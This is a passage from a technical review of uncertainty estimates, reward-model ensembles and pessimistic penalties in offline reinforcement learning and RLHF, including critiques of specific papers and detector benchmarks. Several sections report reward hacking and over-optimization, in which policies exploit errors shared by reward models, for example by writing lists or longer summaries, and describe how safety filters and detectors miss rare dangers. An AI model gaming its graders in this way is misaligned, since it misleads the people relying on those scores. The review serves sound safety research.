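Policy training can easily break this condition. If the ensemble overrates long answers by 1 point on average, the policy learns to write them. The next candidate's error then averages 1 point, and the bound is 1 point too low whatever K is. Afrin and Shihab say their result does not certify unrestricted training of a policy against its graders.

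### What the audits found

Afrin and Shihab first checked the bounds on simulated Gaussian errors, in 120 combinations of ensemble size, error correlation and K. No average exceeded its bound. The largest error reached up to 79% of its bound, but the loss in quality never exceeded 12% of its bound, so the bound on quality loss is very loose.

They then tested real reward models, networks trained to predict which response people would prefer. Two small language models each wrote 32 responses to each of 200 prompts, and a separate reward model, kept out of the ensembles, served as the measure of true quality. Using four graders instead of one reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four graders were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The separate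 reward model may share errors with the graders, in which case the true overstatement was larger.

A further test used school mathematics problems, where an exact answer replaces the stand-in. A perfect chooser would have found a correct response among the 32 for about 37% of the 120 test problems. These are the shares for which each rule, using up to five graders, chose a correct one:

| Rule for choosing | Correct choices |
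|---|---|
| Best single grader | 7.5% |
| Average of five | 10.0% |
| Lowest of five | 10.8% |
| Average minus λ times the spread | 10.8% |

The uncertainty penalty was not significantly better than the plain average (the 95% interval for the difference was −1.7 to 4.2 percentage points). Only about 3% of the generated answers were correct, so this test had little power to detect a difference between the two rules.

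Afrin and Shihab also tried to certify the search on these problems, using measured errors and known limits on the scores. The median estimated variance was small, at 0.017, but the allowance for having only 80 pairs of responses was 0.61, so none of the 855 certificates was tighter than the largest error the scoring scale allows. A useful certificate would need around 100,000 pairs.

### Reward models as a test case

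Researchers have studied this kind of selection most closely in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that accurate predictions on the original responses do not guarantee that the reward model will work well on responses from the optimized language model. Researchers call it over-optimization when the predicted reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

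With an ensemble of reward models, a cautious rule can take the lowest score or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both rules and the plain mean from one formula:

cautious reward = −β·log(average of e^(−r/β))

The average is over the plausible rewards r. The result is close to the mean reward when β is very large and close to the lowest plausible reward when β is very small. For Gaussian rewards it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so a smaller β penalizes variance more.

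Most of the detailed experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and their reward models had at most about 3 billion parameters. These experiments are better evidence about the mechanism than about the size of the effect in current systems.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned an ensemble of copies of one pretrained language model to choose the better of two summaries. The copies had different randomly initialized final layers and different random samples of the training data. So that the right answers were known, the researchers trained one model on all the human comparisons and used its probabilities to generate labels. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its true error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42. If disagreement and error followed a joint Gaussian distribution, a correlation of 0.36 would mean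 that ranking two inputs by disagreement gets their order of error wrong about 38% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The ensemble's combined probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated, even on news articles from a different dataset. An operator who checked only calibration would have trusted a disagreement signal that was barely informative. Labeling the examples with the most disagreement also worked no better than labeling random ones. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. The two did not optimize a policy against the ensemble.

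### When conservative scoring worked

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, optimized against ensembles. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labeled pairs of responses. The researchers trained five much smaller reward models on these labels. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

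With best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses, the lowest-score rule and the variance penalty showed no over-optimization up to 12,500 responses per prompt, but the plain mean over-optimized when labels were noisy. Ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, both conservative rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Preventing it also required a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. When the ensemble used a conservative rule, a KL weight of 0.01 was enough, with almost no loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

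The difference between best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning fits the condition for adaptive search. Best-of-n selection always draws from the same policy, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy in response to the scores.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five reward models during reinforcement learning with noisy labels. It grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized their mean score, but only about 20% when the score included a variance penalty. They take this as evidence that the penalty stops the policy from exploiting any single reward model that overrates a response. But the policy was trained to keep that variance low, so a low final variance does not show that the remaining errors are small.

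### Pretraining seeds and shared tricks

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether more varied ensembles resist optimization better. At each of three sizes, they pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate.

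The reward models' scores diverged when one model selected the best of n summaries and the others scored its choice. The table gives average scores for the largest size.

| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that chose | From models with the same pretraining | From models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
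| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model chose from 64 summaries, it scored its choice 0.53 higher than models with different pretraining did. Models with the same pretraining also scored it higher than those models did, by about half as much. Part of a reward model's error therefore comes from its pretraining, and an ensemble built on one pretrained model would not detect that part. The full overstatement may be larger, because all 25 models learned from the same human comparisons.

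Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and used them to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting policy's on 90.0% of prompts when the ensemble members had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used instead. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean did not improve either ensemble at this size.

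In reinforcement learning, the gains depended heavily on the KL penalty. The next table shows results for a chat assistant trained against the smallest reward models. Higher scores from the larger reward model are better.

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus spread | 1.59 | 0.24 |
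| Pretraining seeds, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus spread | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every score fell when the researchers halved the KL weight. Varying the pretraining helped far more than subtracting the spread, which helped one kind of ensemble slightly and hurt the other. With larger reward models, halving the KL weight usually raised the scores, so the drop is partly due to weak reward models.

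All the ensemble members also rewarded some of the same tricks. The share of the assistant's answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Models trained for summary quality came to write summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves to regions far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

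A newer test had a similar result. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with 7 billion parameters against ensembles of four reward models, using either the lowest score or a variance penalty. The policy still over-optimized in both versions. The paper proposes a rival method, so the researchers had less reason to tune these baselines carefully.

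Dai and colleagues also measured how training changes the reward model's accuracy. They called a response supported if it used only words that a model of the reward training data considered possible at each point. The reward model picked the better of two responses 75.91% of the time for supported responses and 58.10% for unsupported ones, which became more common as training went on. Adaptive search therefore breaks the bound's condition, because the policy moves to responses on which the errors follow a different distribution.

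### Does conservative training make later hacking worse?

In the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox* (June 2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues report that caution in one stage of training can cause problems in the next. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model on a fixed set of human preferences. A coefficient β, set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38, controlled how strongly training kept each version close to the original model.

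Each version then trained online on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as its reward. To measure reward hacking, Sahoo and colleagues divided this score and the share of correct answers by their values at the first step. They then subtracted the scaled share of correct answers from the scaled score and added up the positive differences over the run. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. They conclude that more conservative offline training amplifies later reward hacking.

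The evidence for this is thin. The paper reports one result for each setting, and three results fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so the claimed significance level of p < 0.05 can't be right. The paper derives an ideal β from a curve with three free parameters fitted to only three points, so the perfect fit is no evidence for the curve, as the authors partly acknowledge.

The measure of hacking is also fragile because it divides by a starting value that can be close to zero. In the least conservative run, the difference reached about −3 million. The formula adds about 0.0000001 to the starting value to avoid dividing by zero, so if the first batch had no correct answers, a later accuracy of 36% would count as 3 million, which would explain the figure. The difference would then be a large negative number at almost every later step, and the measure counts negative differences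 as zero. The lowest hacking score might therefore come from an unlucky first batch rather than less hacking.

The same β also set the strength of the KL penalty during online training, so the three runs differed in both stages and the experiment does not isolate the effect of offline training.

Average disagreement among the reward models rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but the mechanism Sahoo and colleagues propose does not match their measurements well. They argue that conservative training makes the policy's output less varied, which pushes its responses away from the reward models' training data and makes those models disagree more. However, the three policies' outputs were almost equally varied, with entropies of 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative policy's responses were the closest to the reward models' training data. A derivation in the appendix also implies that a higher β increases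 entropy, the opposite of the paper's proposition.

The online stage did not subtract this disagreement from the reward, so the experiment does not test an uncertainty penalty. At most, it concerns whether staying close to recorded behavior in one stage protects a policy in the next. Answering that question would take several random seeds for each β, the same KL weight in all the online runs, and scores and accuracies reported without the division.

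## Ways to repair the estimate, and what each assumes

Afrin and Shihab prove that no repair can work from the ensemble's predictions alone, because an error that all members share can't be detected from them. A repair has to add something else, such as random functions, a measure of distance from the data, held-out records, or a term that keeps the agent close to recorded behavior. Whether the repair protects an agent depends on how well that addition fits the environment.

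### Random functions that keep the members apart

In the earlier braking example, weight decay could make every ensemble member give an icy road the same prediction as a dry one. Osband and colleagues proposed randomized prior functions to keep the members different. Member k predicts

f_k(x) + b·g_k(x)

where g_k is a network with random weights that training never changes, and b sets its scale. Training adjusts only f_k, so that the sum fits the records. Where there are records, f_k learns to cancel g_k and the members agree. Elsewhere nothing forces it to do so, and the members can keep different predictions.

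Suppose each g_k adds a random distance on ice, with a standard deviation of 5 meters across the members. Weight decay still removes the surface's effect from every f_k but does not change g_k, so the predicted braking distances on ice have a standard deviation of 5 meters instead of zero.

The method assumes that the environment varies about as much outside the data as the random functions do. If ice adds 60 meters, the error is 12 times the spread. A designer could raise b until the spread is 60 meters, but then a change in any harmless input that was constant in the records, such as the color of the dashboard, would also produce a huge spread.

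For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure, with noise added to the training targets, draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. No such proof exists for deep networks. A flexible f_k might even learn to cancel g_k everywhere, which would eliminate the spread. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that random priors improved learning on hard tasks with rare rewards, but see no explicit evidence that the resulting uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate.

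Those gains came from exploration, where a poor estimate does less harm than it does offline. Smit, Ponnambalam and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to offline learning in *PEBL*. Their agent uses a Q-network with several output heads and random priors, and penalizes values by the heads' standard deviation. They report that it often beat the best earlier methods on benchmarks. But a high score can have causes other than a good uncertainty estimate, as Sims and colleagues showed for dynamics penalties.

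### Uncertainty that rises with distance

Other models are designed so that their uncertainty depends on distance. Charpentier and colleagues added two of them to a deep Q-network, a standard agent that chooses among a few fixed actions. In both, an encoder network turns the state into a list of features.

Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process on the features, one for each action. Its variance for a feature vector z is

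c − kᵀCk

where c is the variance before any data, k lists the similarity of z to each of a set of learned reference points, and C is a fixed matrix. Similarity falls to zero with distance, so the variance rises to c.

A posterior network estimates how densely the training data fill the space around z and converts this density into a count n, as if it had seen n similar examples. Its output is a weighted average:

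(n₀·prior + n·prediction)/(n₀ + n)

Here the prior is a deliberately vague guess that counts as n₀ = 1 example. The network's own prediction has 99% of the weight when n is 99 and about 1% when n is 0.01.

Charpentier and colleagues prove that the uncertainty of deep kernel learning approaches its prior level as a state moves outward along almost any straight line from the origin, and cite a matching theorem for posterior networks. The guarantee has several conditions:

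- The encoder uses ReLU-type units, so its features eventually follow a straight line, αVx + a.
- The rows of V are linearly independent, which ensures that the features keep moving away from the training data.
- The similarity function or density estimate falls to zero far from the data.
- The state can grow without limit.

The condition that V's rows be independent can't hold in the paper's experiments. The encoder for deep kernel learning produced 64 features from states of four, six or eight numbers, so V has 64 rows of at most eight numbers each, and at most eight of those rows can be independent. The proof only needs V to be nonzero, which is much easier to satisfy. V would be zero in a region where a whole layer of units is switched off, because the features would stop changing with the state.

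Far from the data, a Gaussian process's prediction also returns to the prior mean, unlike a ReLU ensemble's, so the penalized score approaches the prior mean minus λ√c. The designer knows both numbers in advance and can check that this limit is lower than the scores of familiar actions. But the theorem does not establish how far from the data the score gets close to it, and feature collapse can still make a moderately unfamiliar state look familiar.

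Charpentier and colleagues trained agents on three simple control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and landing on the moon), then replaced the states with random noise. Deep kernel learning and posterior networks detected the change very well, while dropout and ensembles of 80 networks did poorly. The noise was probably easy to detect, at least in the pole task, where an episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds this about four times in five.

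Both distance-aware models also assigned higher uncertainty when the researchers disturbed the states instead of replacing them. Disturbed actions were the hardest case, and none of the methods has a guarantee for them. Only the posterior network's uncertainty fell during training. The agents learned online and subtracted no penalty, so the study did not measure whether such estimates would make an offline agent safer.

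### Rescaling with held-out data

Conformal prediction corrects the scale of an estimate using records held back from training. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, computes an error score for each held-out record and sorts the scores. With 99 records, the threshold for 90% coverage is the 90th smallest score. A new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. This works for any distribution of errors.

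The argument requires the scores, including the new one, to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Records drawn at random from one pool satisfy this, but the steps of a new policy do not, because the policy's actions determine which states it visits.

Suppose 95% of the recorded steps are on dry roads and 5% are on wet roads, and every error on a wet road is larger than any error on a dry one. A threshold that covers 90% of all recorded steps then covers about 95% of the dry steps and none of the wet ones. If the new policy drives on wet roads half the time, coverage falls from 90% to about 47%.

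A weighted version of the method can correct for this by weighting each held-out score by how often the new policy visits such states relative to how often they appear in the records. Here each wet-road score would get a weight of ten and each dry-road score a weight of about one half. The weighting can't correct for driving on ice, because the records contain no icy roads and so there are no scores to reweight.

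Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, uses the plain, unweighted version in an offline agent. UNIQ builds on IQL, which avoids untried actions by learning a state value V(s) from recorded actions only. In IQL a setting τ determines whether V(s) is close to the average value of the recorded actions (τ = 0.5) or to the best of them (τ near 1). UNIQ lowers τ in states with high uncertainty, measured as

u(s) = spread of V(s) / q

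The spread is the standard deviation across three value networks. The threshold q comes from the errors |r + γV(s′) − V(s)| on the 20% of records held back.

Because q is a single number for all states, dividing by it can't change the ranking of states or correct a spread that is too small only far from the data. Singh made a finer correction of the same kind, with a separate factor for each forecast length. Upadhyay describes q as a scale factor that makes tasks comparable and does not claim a guarantee for individual states. The conformal guarantee applies to the errors on held-out records, not to the spread. If the three networks agree on a wrong value, u is zero and UNIQ treats the state as well covered. UNIQ also subtracts κ times the spread from the training targets, but this penalty doesn't use q, and Upadhyay set κ separately for each task.

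UNIQ averaged 85.2 over nine D4RL datasets and three random seeds, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC, whose larger ensemble needs much more memory. Tests of UNIQ's components on four tasks provide little evidence that its uncertainty estimate is responsible for the gain over IQL. The full method averaged 59.4 on these tasks, and removing the division by q cut this to 45.2. But a version with a single value network at each τ level, whose spread is always zero, still scored 59.1.

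These tests used only one seed, and their results do not fit the main results. On one Hopper dataset, the single-seed score was 59.3, while the three-seed average was 101.6. If that seed were one of the three, the other two would have to average about 123, higher than any score in the paper's main table. The two sets of results therefore probably come from different set-ups.

### Scoring novelty without a spread

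A novelty detector estimates how much an input differs from the records. It doesn't compare several predictions of the outcome.

Random network distillation uses two networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each input into a list of numbers, and the other trains on the records to reproduce that list. The second network's error is the novelty score. The method is closely related to randomized priors, because the second network learns to cancel a random function wherever there are records. The method assumes that the second network's error will be high on unfamiliar inputs. If the network generalizes too well, those inputs get low novelty scores.

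The score also doesn't depend on consequences. A network trained only on dry roads may reproduce the random output as badly for a new dashboard color as for ice. Lu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in dynamics models, where distance from the data often did not match the size of the error.

DOSER, the method in *Beyond Penalization*, detects novelty with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. Wang and colleagues train one diffusion model on the recorded actions, given the state, and another on the recorded states. To score an action, they add random noise to it, have the model restore it, and measure the distance between the original and restored versions. Because the model learned to restore recorded actions, it tends to pull an unfamiliar action toward a familiar one, which gives a high score. An action counts as out of distribution if its score exceeds a chosen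 percentile of the recorded actions' scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile, for example, would flag 1% of recorded actions, but it does not determine how many unfamiliar actions the detector misses.

DOSER does not penalize every action it flags. It uses a learned dynamics model to predict the next state, and then applies two tests:

1. The state detector must find the predicted state familiar.
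2. The value of that state must be at least as high as the value of the state predicted after the best familiar action, which DOSER picks from ten samples.

If the action passes both tests, training pulls its Q-value toward that of the best familiar action plus a bonus. Otherwise, training pulls the Q-value toward the lowest possible return, R_min/(1−γ), which resembles the value of MOReL's HALT state.

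Wang and colleagues report that DOSER matches or beats earlier methods on D4RL, especially on data from weak policies. However, its tests rely on a dynamics model and a value function for an action that the detector has flagged as unfamiliar. Berger and colleagues observed models predicting that a robot that had lost its balance would return to running normally. With such a model, DOSER could correctly flag the action that causes the fall and then reward it, because the predicted next state is familiar and valuable.

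### A benchmark of detectors

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated moon landing. They fitted the detectors to 30 ordinary episodes of a well-trained policy and then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine control or altered physics. Each fault began a third of the way through an episode, and each detector scored 20 episodes per fault.

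Some detectors' scores rise during any episode, even without a fault. To avoid mistaking this rise for detection, Mittag and colleagues compared the scores after a fault with scores at the same time steps of a fault-free episode. This control lowered one detector's separation score from 0.901 to 0.539, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows the six best detectors' average results over the nine faults. The last column is the share of ordinary steps that a detector would flag if its threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps.

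| Detector | Separation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of a dynamics ensemble | 0.874 | 38% |
| Statistics of recent steps | 0.839 | 38% |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 61% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% |
| Reconstruction error (autoencoder) | 0.705 | 67% |
| Distance from the average, scaled by covariance | 0.649 | 74% |

The best detector compares predicted next states with the one that followed, so it can't score an action before the agent takes it, as an uncertainty penalty must. Ensemble disagreement can be computed in advance, but using it to catch 95% of the faulty steps would mean flagging almost two thirds of the ordinary ones.

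No detector was best for every fault. Detectors using statistics of recent steps identified noisy or missing sensor readings almost perfectly. The hardest fault to detect changed the physics only when the policy fired the main engine, and the best separation score for it was 0.636. This fault is closest to the problem of a pessimistic agent, which needs to know whether a particular action will have unexpected results.

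A detector can rank steps well and still raise its alarm late. After a fault began, the prediction-error detector took an average of 272 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm, whereas the detector based on recent steps took 49. The prediction-error detector's threshold was its highest score on held-out ordinary steps, which made false alarms rare but delayed detection.

Mittag and colleagues tested one task and one policy, and they present the rankings as an illustration of the benchmark. The faults changed the environment or the sensors while the policy stayed the same, so the results are only indirect evidence about a policy that chooses unfamiliar actions. The benchmark did not include random network distillation or a diffusion-based detector.

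### Lowering values without an estimate

COMBO, a 2021 method from a team that included some of MOPO's authors, uses no uncertainty estimate, because its designers considered such estimates difficult and unreliable for deep networks. It trains a Q-function on a mixture of recorded and model-generated steps, pushing down the values of state-action pairs from the model's rollouts and pushing up the values of recorded pairs.

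The size of the resulting penalty is easy to derive if each state-action pair has its own freely adjustable value. Let d be the share of recorded steps that fall on a pair, ρ the share of model-generated steps, and f the fraction of recorded steps in the mixture. Training then minimizes the sum over all pairs of

β·(ρ − d)·Q + ½·(f·d + (1 − f)·ρ)·(Q − target)²

Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives

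Q = target − β·(ρ − d)/(f·d + (1 − f)·ρ)

If a pair appears as often in the rollouts as in the records, ρ equals d and the penalty is zero. If it appears only in the rollouts, d is zero and the penalty is β/(1 − f), which is 2β for an even mixture (f = 1/2).

COMBO therefore penalizes a state-action pair that is missing from the records even if every dynamics model agrees about it, unlike a disagreement penalty. But the penalty is the same whether the missing pair is harmless or disastrous, and it doesn't fully offset an overestimate larger than 2β at that step. With neural networks the formula no longer holds exactly, because changing the value of one pair also changes the values of others.

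Smit and colleagues argue that COMBO uses the concentration of data as a stand-in for information, and group it with methods that keep the policy close to recorded behavior. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reports average scores on 12 D4RL datasets of 66.8 for COMBO, 61.6 for its model-free relative CQL, and 70.3 for MOPO. MOPO scored only about half as high in Lu and colleagues' comparison, so these figures do not show which kind of penalty is better.

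### Planning over many models

Bayesian methods use a probability distribution, the posterior, over possible models of the environment's dynamics. The agent seeks a high average return over this distribution instead of subtracting a penalty for each uncertain action. In practice an ensemble of dynamics models approximates the posterior, so these methods still depend on the ensemble's members differing from one another.

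The paper on NEUBAY, the agent with long rollouts and no penalty, illustrates the idea with two slot machines. The records contain only plays of machine A, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's disagreement is roughly ten times as large for machine B as for A, so an agent with a sufficient penalty always plays A. The Bayesian agent tries B, remembers the results and continues with whichever machine pays better. Trying B is worthwhile because a losing play does little harm and the agent gains a lot if B is better. If the first play of B could be ruinous, the agent would avoid it only if enough of its models predicted the ruin.

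NEUBAY's average scores fell when the researchers used fewer than its usual 100 dynamics models:

| Benchmark | 100 models | 20 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, D4RL | 80.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Simulated robots, NeoRL | 64.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 |
| Robot hand (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| AntMaze (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 |

The method also did worst where the records were narrow. Of the medium-quality datasets, it was among the best methods on 5 of the 7 with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. A competent, careful operator is likely to produce narrow records.

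PhyB, the method in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, is more cautious. For each state and action, it keeps the k models that predict the lowest future value and averages their predictions, with more weight on the lower ones. Suppose four models predict values of 10, 9, 8 and 3, for a plain average of 7.5. If PhyB keeps the lowest two and gives the 3 about 73% of the weight, its estimate is 4.3.

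The PhyB paper proves that its average estimate exceeds the true return by at most

2δγ²·R_max·D/(1−γ)³ + λγ·log k/(1−γ)

Here δ is the probability that the ensemble does not contain the true dynamics, D measures how far the true dynamics can then be from the models that PhyB keeps, and λ controls how evenly PhyB weights those models. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the first term is about 2 million times δ·D, so it is smaller than the full range of returns only if δ·D is below about one in 10,000. The paper describes the condition on δ as easy to meet when the data have sufficient coverage and the pool of models is large. But the data do not cover an unfamiliar action, and the models in a large pool can all be wrong about it if they are trained on the same data.

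*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also drops the pessimism. Its method, PSPO, trains ten dynamics models and repeatedly adjusts how often each one generates simulated steps. A model's weight is proportional to e^(−βF), where F is the average squared gap between the current Q-values and the targets the model implies. F does not compare the model's predictions with recorded next states, so the weights favor models whose implied targets are close to the current Q-values.

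Weighting the models this way can reinforce an error in the Q-function. Suppose the Q-function wrongly gives a value of 10 to the steps in a batch. One model correctly predicts trouble and implies a target of 7, while another predicts none and implies 9. The squared gaps are 9 and 1, so with β = 1 the wrong model gets about 3,000 times the weight of the right one. Lin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the Q-function, the weights and the policy converge to a state where they are consistent with one another, but they may still be inconsistent with the environment.

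PSPO averaged 91.2 on 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for the best competing method. In some tasks, the weight became concentrated on a few models. Lin and colleagues measure this with the effective number of models, which is 10 if all models have equal weight and 1 if one model has all the weight. Late in training, this number ranged from 1.7 to 7.5 across nine datasets and was at most 2 for HalfCheetah. Giving the models equal weight lowered the score on every dataset, by 2% to 68%, so the reweighting helps on these benchmarks even though it can favor a wrong model.

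PSPO also subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the behavior policy, a protection that does not depend on the ensemble. Without this penalty, scores fell on all 18 datasets, by 5% to 79%. The models' predicted returns were also consistently higher than the returns the policy earned.

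## Whether penalties can block rare catastrophic actions

PSPO's gains, like those of most offline methods, are in average return on a benchmark. Benchmark scores provide little evidence about whether a penalty will block the one irreversible action an operator fears.

### Average return and irreversible harm

D4RL scores an agent by its average return over test episodes. When the simulated Hopper robot falls, the episode ends early with a lower return, and the next one starts with the robot upright. A policy that falls occasionally can therefore still score well.

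Suppose a policy earns 100 in an ordinary episode but causes a disaster, scored as 0, once in 10,000 episodes. Its average return is 99.99. Scoring the disaster at −1,000,000 would lower the true average to about 0, but a test of 100 episodes would still have a 99% chance of containing no disaster. A tester would need about 30,000 disaster-free episodes to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

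Even in safety research, "safe" often refers to return. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) uses it for a policy update that does not make the return substantially worse, and evaluates its method by scores on 57 Atari games. In one of the paper's examples, the policy that collects the data almost never enters a region where every action earns a negative reward. The world model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there, but the error barely affects its training loss, which averages over the collected steps. The best policy according to the model therefore heads for that region.

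Their method limits each update to less than doubling an action's probability, so the agent can learn from a few bad results before it commits to the action. This does not prevent irreversible harm from the first bad result.

### The arithmetic of rare disasters

Suppose an agent chooses among 100,000 candidate actions, of which 100 are catastrophic. A detector, such as a threshold on ensemble disagreement, flags 95% of the catastrophic actions and 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 catastrophic actions and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 98% of the flagged actions are harmless. It misses the other 5 catastrophic actions.

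An agent that picked at random among the unflagged actions would choose a catastrophic one about once in 19,000 decisions, compared with once in 1,000 without the detector. If it made 50 such decisions a second, it would still choose a catastrophic action about every six minutes.

An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted reward can do far worse. If the 5 missed actions have the highest predicted rewards, it chooses one of them every time. This is a realistic worry because searching for high predicted rewards favors overrated actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls high rewards that exist only in an overconfident model "false treasures" and warns that policy optimization can amplify these errors even when they are rare.

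The operator could lower the threshold to catch more. Suppose the detector's scores follow one Gaussian for harmless actions and another, with the same spread but a higher mean, for catastrophic ones. If it misses each catastrophic action independently, the trade-off is as follows:

| Catastrophic actions caught | Expected misses out of 100 | Chance of missing none | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
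| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 42% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 67% |

To have a 99% chance of catching every harmful action, the detector has to flag two thirds of the harmless ones. This detector is unusually good, with a separation score of 0.99. Ensemble disagreement scored 0.72 on the faults in Mittag and colleagues' moon-landing task. False alarms do little harm while good alternatives remain, but a strict threshold may rule out every action that would complete the task.

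### Tests that count failures

A few experiments have measured harm directly. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, trained a simulated vehicle to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. Five networks, each run 20 times with dropout, predict the probability of a collision for each of 11 maneuvers. The vehicle picks the maneuver with the lowest cost:

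cost = 200·variance + 25·mean + 2·time to goal

The variance and mean are those of the 100 predicted probabilities. In tests with noisy or missing observations that it had not encountered in training, the vehicle collided less often than a version that ignored uncertainty. But if all 100 predictions for a dangerous maneuver are close to zero, their variance and mean are too, and only the time to the goal matters.

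*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a safety filter. A safety filter checks each action that a policy or human operator proposes and substitutes a backup if the action looks unsafe.

UNISafe trains a classifier on labeled examples to identify failures among the latent states of a world model. It also treats an imagined step as a failure if an ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold, much as MOReL sends such steps to HALT. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then trains a safety value, which is negative if even the best actions lead to failure, and a backup policy that maximizes it. The safety value depends on the worst moment ahead instead of a sum over time, so later rewards can't make up for a failure.

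Seo and colleagues measure disagreement with an entropy difference similar to mutual information. They set the threshold with conformal prediction on held-out trajectories, which limits false alarms on familiar data but does not limit how often dangers are missed.

They first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training data held 1,000 safe trajectories, none of which entered the forbidden area. The filter correctly identified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. With the threshold raised by 0.3, it identified only 43% of the unsafe states. A version based only on the familiarity of the predicted state identified 56% of them, because the world model tends to predict familiar states even after unfamiliar actions, as Berger and colleagues also observed.

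In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top one on the stack. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Conservative values (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Conservative values (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
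| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe, variance of the members' means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe, entropy difference | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Disagreement helped, since the two UNISafe versions in the table had the fewest failures. The CQL and COMBO filters, which do not estimate uncertainty, helped little or not at all.

Even with UNISafe, the arm failed about one time in five. The unfiltered policy failed 41% of the time, and the training data included many of its failures, so the test mostly measured protection against common and partly familiar accidents. Seo and colleagues say that the filter does not guarantee zero failures, and they warn that their ensemble, which is separate from the world model, may not capture the world model's true uncertainty.

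### When the ensemble was confidently wrong

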